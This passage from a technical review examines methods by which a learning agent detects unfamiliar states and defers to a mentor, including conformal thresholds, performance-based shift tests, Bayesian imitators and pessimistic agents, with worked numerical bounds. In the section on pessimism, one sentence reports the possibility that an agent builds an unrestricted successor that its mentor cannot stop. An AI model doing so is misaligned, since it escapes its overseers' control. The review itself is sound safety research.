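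The limit is an average over all the sets of runs the designer might have collected. If the scores are independent, there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that nine runs will give a threshold with a long-run false alarm rate above 20%.

The proof uses only the ranks of familiar scores, so it holds for any detector, however bad. A detector that gave every run a random number would also meet the 10% limit, but it would miss about 90% of unfamiliar runs. The same is true of a detector whose features omit the amount of coffee in a cup, if unfamiliar runs differ from familiar ones only in having a full cup.

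A designer could limit misses in the same way, but only with unfamiliar examples that are exchangeable with those the agent will meet later, and nobody can collect these for a place the agent has never been. Limiting the miss rate to 0.1%, the rate that doubled the limit on damage in the million-step example, would take at least 999 such examples.

Correlated states weaken even the limit on false alarms. Suppose a designer records 200 images in each of five runs and treats them as 1,000 separate examples. If the lighting differs between runs but stays constant within each one, the designer has only five examples of lighting. A sixth run under a brighter lamp could then exceed the threshold in all 200 images. Using one peak score per run avoids this problem, as Xu and colleagues did in effect with their robot monitor, but five runs cannot support a limit below one in six, or about 17%. The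 agent's learning can also break exchangeability, because a policy that changes after the mentor's answers will visit different states from those in the calibration runs.

Conformal thresholds limit how often the agent flags a familiar state, but not how often it accepts an unfamiliar one. They therefore only partly support the premise that the agent can tell when it is not near the demonstrations.

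### Inferring a shift from poor performance

*Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and Majumdar, 2022) tests a policy's performance instead of how familiar its inputs are. It counts new environments as out-of-distribution only if the policy performs worse there, on average, than in training.

The method starts with a proven limit on the policy's cost. The designer chooses a probability distribution over policies before seeing any data, adjusts it using the training environments, and draws one policy from the result. A theorem from PAC-Bayes theory then gives a limit, C̄. With a chosen confidence, such as 99%, the policy's true average cost in training conditions is at most C̄. This limit is the average cost on the training environments plus a margin that grows with the size of the adjustment and shrinks as the number of training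 environments increases.

The robot then tries the policy in n new environments and records the average cost C. If conditions were no worse than in training, the probability of an average cost at least this high would be at most

exp(−2n(C − C̄)²)

whenever C is above C̄. If this figure is below 5%, the robot concludes that conditions have become worse.

One of the test policies learned to grasp 500 simulated mugs, with a cost of 1 for each failure and 0 for each success. Its failure rate had a proven limit of 10%. If it failed to grasp four out of five bowls, the formula would give 0.7%, which is low enough to conclude that there had been a shift. Three failures in ten attempts would give 45%, which is inconclusive. At a steady failure rate of 30%, it would take about 38 attempts, including 11 failures, to reach a conclusion.

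*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, reports that a real robot arm needed only three bowls to detect the shift. In a simulated test with a drone that avoids obstacles, the obstacles were arranged differently from those in training, but the drone flew just as well. A detector based on the maximum softmax probability flagged every set of ten such environments, and one based on the largest logit flagged 98.6% of the sets, while the performance test flagged 0.1%.

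The performance test also detected the effect of a strong fan on a real drone after ten flights, although wind does not appear in the policy's depth images. However, ten flights were not enough to establish a shift when the gaps between obstacles were narrower than in training. In simulation, the two confidence-based detectors caught small increases in cost more often than the performance test did.

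The longer version adds a test for the opposite conclusion, that conditions are no worse than in training. If neither test is conclusive, the result is "unknown". A designer can limit the chance of either wrong conclusion to 5%, for example. A false negative here means wrongly reaching the second conclusion, so the limit does not cover harmful shifts that produce an "unknown" result. The designer still has to decide what the robot should do when the result is "unknown".

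A favourable conclusion also takes many trials. With a 5% limit on error, split into 1% for the training bound and 4% for the trials, the mug-grasping policy would need at least 161 grasps without a failure. This is because the observed failure rate over n trials must be at least √(ln 25/(2n)) below the training failure rate, which is itself below 10%.

This approach assumes that the agent can tell when its policy is doing worse than it should, rather than when it is far from its demonstrations. That is closer to what a designer wants to know, but the agent finds out only by failing. This may be acceptable when failure means a few dropped mugs, but not when it means hitting a pedestrian. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted performance in future work so that the agent wouldn't have to fail first, but the predictor would be another learned model that might be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

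### Distances learned from behaviour

Another option is to keep the distance rule but learn a distance in which states are close when they call for similar behaviour. The bisimulation metric is one such distance. For states s and s′, it is

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [|r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γW(s, s′, a)],

where r is the reward, γ is a discount factor, and W is the average distance between the next states when the possible outcomes are paired as closely as possible. The definition refers to itself, because W depends on d. To solve it, one starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they settle.

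With this distance, local generalisation can be proved if the mentor acts optimally. The total discounted reward from taking an action and then acting optimally differs by at most d between states s and s′, and so does the best total discounted reward achievable from each. Copying the mentor's action from s′ therefore loses at most 2d in s.

Computing the metric requires the reward and the next state for every action, but demonstrations usually contain no rewards and show only the mentor's action. The metric also treats two states as far apart if any action would have different results in them, even an action no mentor would take, such as throwing the cup.

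A policy-similarity metric compares the mentor's behaviour instead of rewards. In the simplest case, with predictable outcomes, it is

d(s, s′) = D(π(s), π(s′)) + γd(next state from s, next state from s′),

where π(s) is the mentor's action in s, and D is 0 if the two actions are the same and 1 if they differ. A change of lighting that never affects the mentor's actions gives a distance of 0. A full cup and an empty one are at least 1 apart if the mentor tilts only the empty one. If the mentor acts alike in two states for three steps and then differs once, the distance is 0.729 when γ = 0.9. An agent that copied actions only between states less than 1 apart would never copy a wrong one.

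Computing the distance to a new state requires knowing the mentor's action there, which is what the agent would be asking for. The designer can train a network on pairs of demonstrated states to estimate the distance, but the metric's definition does not guarantee that the estimates are accurate elsewhere. Training also tends to make the network ignore every detail that made no difference in the demonstrations. Ignoring lighting is useful, but if every demonstrated cup was empty, the network may also learn to ignore the level of the liquid. Testing it on held-out demonstrations would not reveal the problem, because those cups are empty too.

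A weaker guarantee could still hold if the estimation error has a known bound. If the network never understates a distance by more than η, the loss from each wrong proposal in an accepted state is at most L(ε + η) instead of Lε. In the million-step example, an η of 0.01 would raise the limit on damage from 0.32 to about 3.5. A learned distance may make local generalisation more plausible, but the agent still needs some assurance that the distance estimates are accurate in new states.

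### Abstaining without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent with no mentor. At each step, the agent receives an input of n numbers and either follows a policy it already has (commits) or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while the reward for committing is at most 1 and has no lower limit. The policy earns a positive reward at the origin, where all the numbers are 0, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with always making the better choice.

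The agent can only learn about an input by committing, but one of the paper's two impossibility results shows that it cannot safely commit whatever the input is. If very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance from the origin is infinite, there is a reward function for which any agent that always commits on its first step has infinite expected regret.

The other result shows that caution can also fail. Suppose the agent acts for 1,000 steps, every input is 1,000 units from the origin, and L = 1. In one possible world, committing always gives 1, and in another it always gives −999. An agent that never commits loses 1,000 in the good world, while one that commits even once loses at least 999 in the bad world. If the two worlds are equally likely, the agent loses at least about 500 on average, whatever it does. If the distance grows with the number of steps T, this minimum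 loss grows in proportion to T, so the average regret per step does not approach zero.

Liaw and Plaut's positive result assumes that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Their algorithm always abstains beyond a distance of about ln T. Closer in, it divides the space into small cubes and commits in each until the rewards show that committing there is harmful. Apart from constant factors, its expected regret is at most

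T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

so the average regret per step approaches zero. In a run of a million steps, ln T is 13.8, and with L = 1 a single exploratory mistake costs about 14 at most. If the share of inputs beyond a distance r is 1/r, the agent abstains on about 72,000 inputs because they are too far away.

The first term of the bound grows quickly with the number of dimensions. An agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most T, so the bound is useful only when it is below T. If the constant factors are 1, the first term drops below T after about 24 million steps with one-dimensional inputs and after about 10³⁹⁰ steps with ten-dimensional inputs. The guarantee is therefore of little use for camera images unless a few numbers can describe everything that matters in them.

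The agent doesn't need a mentor, and its policy only has to be good at one point. The agent still has to measure distance, but small errors near the edge of the trusted region do little harm because the possible loss increases gradually. But mistaking an input 10,000 units away for a nearby one could lead to a loss of 9,999. A usable detector would therefore have to be most reliable on extreme inputs, where the networks that Hein and colleagues studied become more confident.

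The guarantee also requires that the agent observe its reward after committing and that its actions not affect which inputs come next. Both conditions are hard for a demonstration learner to meet. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is catastrophic in every run, because any fixed loss becomes negligible in a long enough run.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

A Bayesian agent can decide when to ask for help without using an unfamiliarity score. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis on a list, updates the probabilities as it learns, and asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves guarantees for an imitator of this kind in environments that never reset.

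Each hypothesis is a possible policy of the mentor. The imitator treats a hypothesis as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the mentor. The table shows an example with two plausible hypotheses about how the mentor passes an obstacle.

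| Choice | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pass on the right | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ask the mentor | – | – | 0.2 |

As with an ensemble of networks, the imitator asks only when its hypotheses disagree, so it would never ask if both gave each side a probability of 0.5. This rule can also handle the first full cup. Demonstrations with empty cups fit "always tilt" and "tilt unless the cup is full" equally well, but the two hypotheses disagree completely about a full cup, so the imitator asks. This works only if the observation records the liquid and the list of hypotheses includes the more careful one with enough probability.

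Let w be the initial probability of the correct hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues prove that it remains plausible forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator's chance of choosing an action by itself is never higher than the mentor's chance of choosing it, so it never takes an action that the mentor would never take. They also prove that the expected sum of q³ over all steps, where q is the probability of asking, is at most

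A(24/w + 12)/α³,

where A is the number of possible actions. Because this sum is finite, questions become rarer over time, although they need not stop.

However, the limit can be very large. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the correct hypothesis stays plausible with a probability of at least 99%, but the limit on the sum is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. An imitator that made one decision per second could ask every time for 150 million years without exceeding the limit.

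Another theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of a bad event, based on how probable the event would be if the mentor had acted throughout. With the same numbers and a run of only 100 steps, the bound is below 1 only if the event's probability under the mentor is less than about one in 10¹⁵⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰. In practice, the bound is informative for little beyond things the mentor would never do.

In a simulation, the imitator asked far less often than the worst case allows. It recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, using a list of 531,441 hypotheses about how an expert chooses. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it asked an average of 487 questions. Clients would have left if the recommendations had clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none did in any of the 20 runs. The test was favourable because the correct hypothesis was on the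 list by design.

Cohen and colleagues concede that a human mentor's exact policy probably won't be on any list of hypotheses that a computer can use. The imitator is computable if every hypothesis is a program with a suitable limit on its running time, but comparing so many programs would be impractical. Using a small set of trained networks instead takes less computation, but all of the networks may share the same error.

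### Pessimism about unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can outperform its mentor, which an imitator does not aim to do. The agent can do this because it also receives rewards and has hypotheses about how the world works. It takes the most probable world models that together cover a share β of its belief, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It may ask the mentor when its beliefs suggest that the mentor could do much better, and it always asks when every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

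Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as the agent breaking a glass. The proof works as follows:

1. For any such event, the agent's list includes a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever.
2. Until the event happens, no observation can count against this model any more than against the true one.
3. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps considering this model.
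4. In this model, causing the event earns nothing from then on, so the agent chooses another policy or asks the mentor.

The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at most (1 − β) divided by the initial probability of the pessimistic model. If that probability is one in 100,000, β must be at least 0.9999995 to guarantee a risk of at most 5%. Nobody has to define the event for the agent, but a program must be able to recognise it within set limits on time and memory. The agent's list of possible worlds must also include the true one.

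Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking the mentor approaches zero, but they give no rate for either. Plaut and colleagues note that results of this type compare the agent with how the mentor would do starting from the agent's current situation. An agent that has already destroyed something irreplaceable can still meet this standard, because the mentor could not recover it either. The safety theorem therefore has to provide the protection from irreversible harm.

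*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves a similar effect more simply. Real rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that they could fall as low as −L. After a long period of high rewards, it therefore expects that trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected discounted reward, scaled so that constant rewards of 1 give a value of 1, is −1 or lower. If the agent assigns probability p to rewards being −L from now on, this value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 199, a mentor therefore takes over if p is at least 1%.

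The agent's hypotheses include every world that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on shorter programs. Some short programs predict that everything will go wrong after a particular kind of event, so the agent never completely rules out that possibility. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent will not cause a given event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event. Their upper bound on the expected number of safety handovers is proportional to L, so guarding against a catastrophe that takes 20 more bits to describe raises that bound about a millionfold.

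Mentors also take over at random intervals so that the agent can learn from them. With a discount factor of 0.9, they may act in up to about 34.5% of the first million steps, but only about 5% of the first billion. This lets the agent do about as well as its best mentor, or better, in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. This comparison also starts from the agent's present situation.

No computer can run this agent exactly, because no program can determine in general whether another program will ever finish. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem if its models have time limits, but it is practical only with very simple sets of models. Removing models from the set also weakens the guarantee, because the proof no longer covers worlds and events that the remaining models leave out.

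Giving every possible policy the same initial probability would not help either. The hypotheses would remain evenly divided about every new state, so the cautious imitator would ask in all of them. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone cannot supply a better starting point, because learning which assumptions to make is itself a learning problem. The guarantees for these agents therefore assume that their initial beliefs include the truth, instead of assuming that they can recognise unfamiliar states.

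Such agents are also cautious about harmless novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent may be unable to reach a good outcome beyond its mentors' abilities. They add that it might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be powerless to stop.

### When asking or stopping is unsafe

An agent that recognises an unfamiliar state in time may still have no safe alternative. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres if a remote mentor takes five seconds to answer. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead, it stops after 75 metres, but possibly in a lane with traffic behind it. A robot arm holding a cup can usually stop safely, but a drone that stops its motors falls.

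When a request or stop can itself cause a catastrophe, false alarms do harm as well as waste the mentor's time. In the million-step example, a 5% false alarm rate leads to up to 50,000 needless requests or stops. If each has a probability f of causing a catastrophe, they raise the expected damage by up to 50,000f. Keeping this increase below 0.32, the limit with a perfect detector, requires f to be below about 1 in 156,000. A conformal limit on false alarms is therefore more valuable here, and lowering the threshold to catch more unfamiliar states is no longer clearly safer.

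If both acting and stopping might be catastrophic and the agent has no evidence about which is worse, it can only guess. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and rely on a mentor to resolve it. Liaw and Plaut avoid it by assuming that abstaining always gives a reward of 0. This is reasonable for software that can decline a request, but not for a car on a motorway, where stopping can cause a crash.

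The Bayesian guarantees also depend on a safe handover. Cohen and colleagues' results on the probability of bad events require the environment to respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the mentor chooses it. A steering correction that arrives two seconds late because the car first had to request it does not meet this condition. Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee rules out a catastrophe only if the mentors never cause one, even when they take over after another policy's actions. A skilled driver who takes the wheel as a car enters a bend too fast may be unable to prevent a crash, and a crash that happens while the mentor is in control does not violate the theorem.

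As a precaution, the agent can ask for help while a safe fallback is still available, for example before the car enters a tunnel with no hard shoulder. This requires earlier warning than many of the robot monitors gave. The agent must also predict whether its fallback will work in the unfamiliar conditions. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance would be 450 metres instead of 75.
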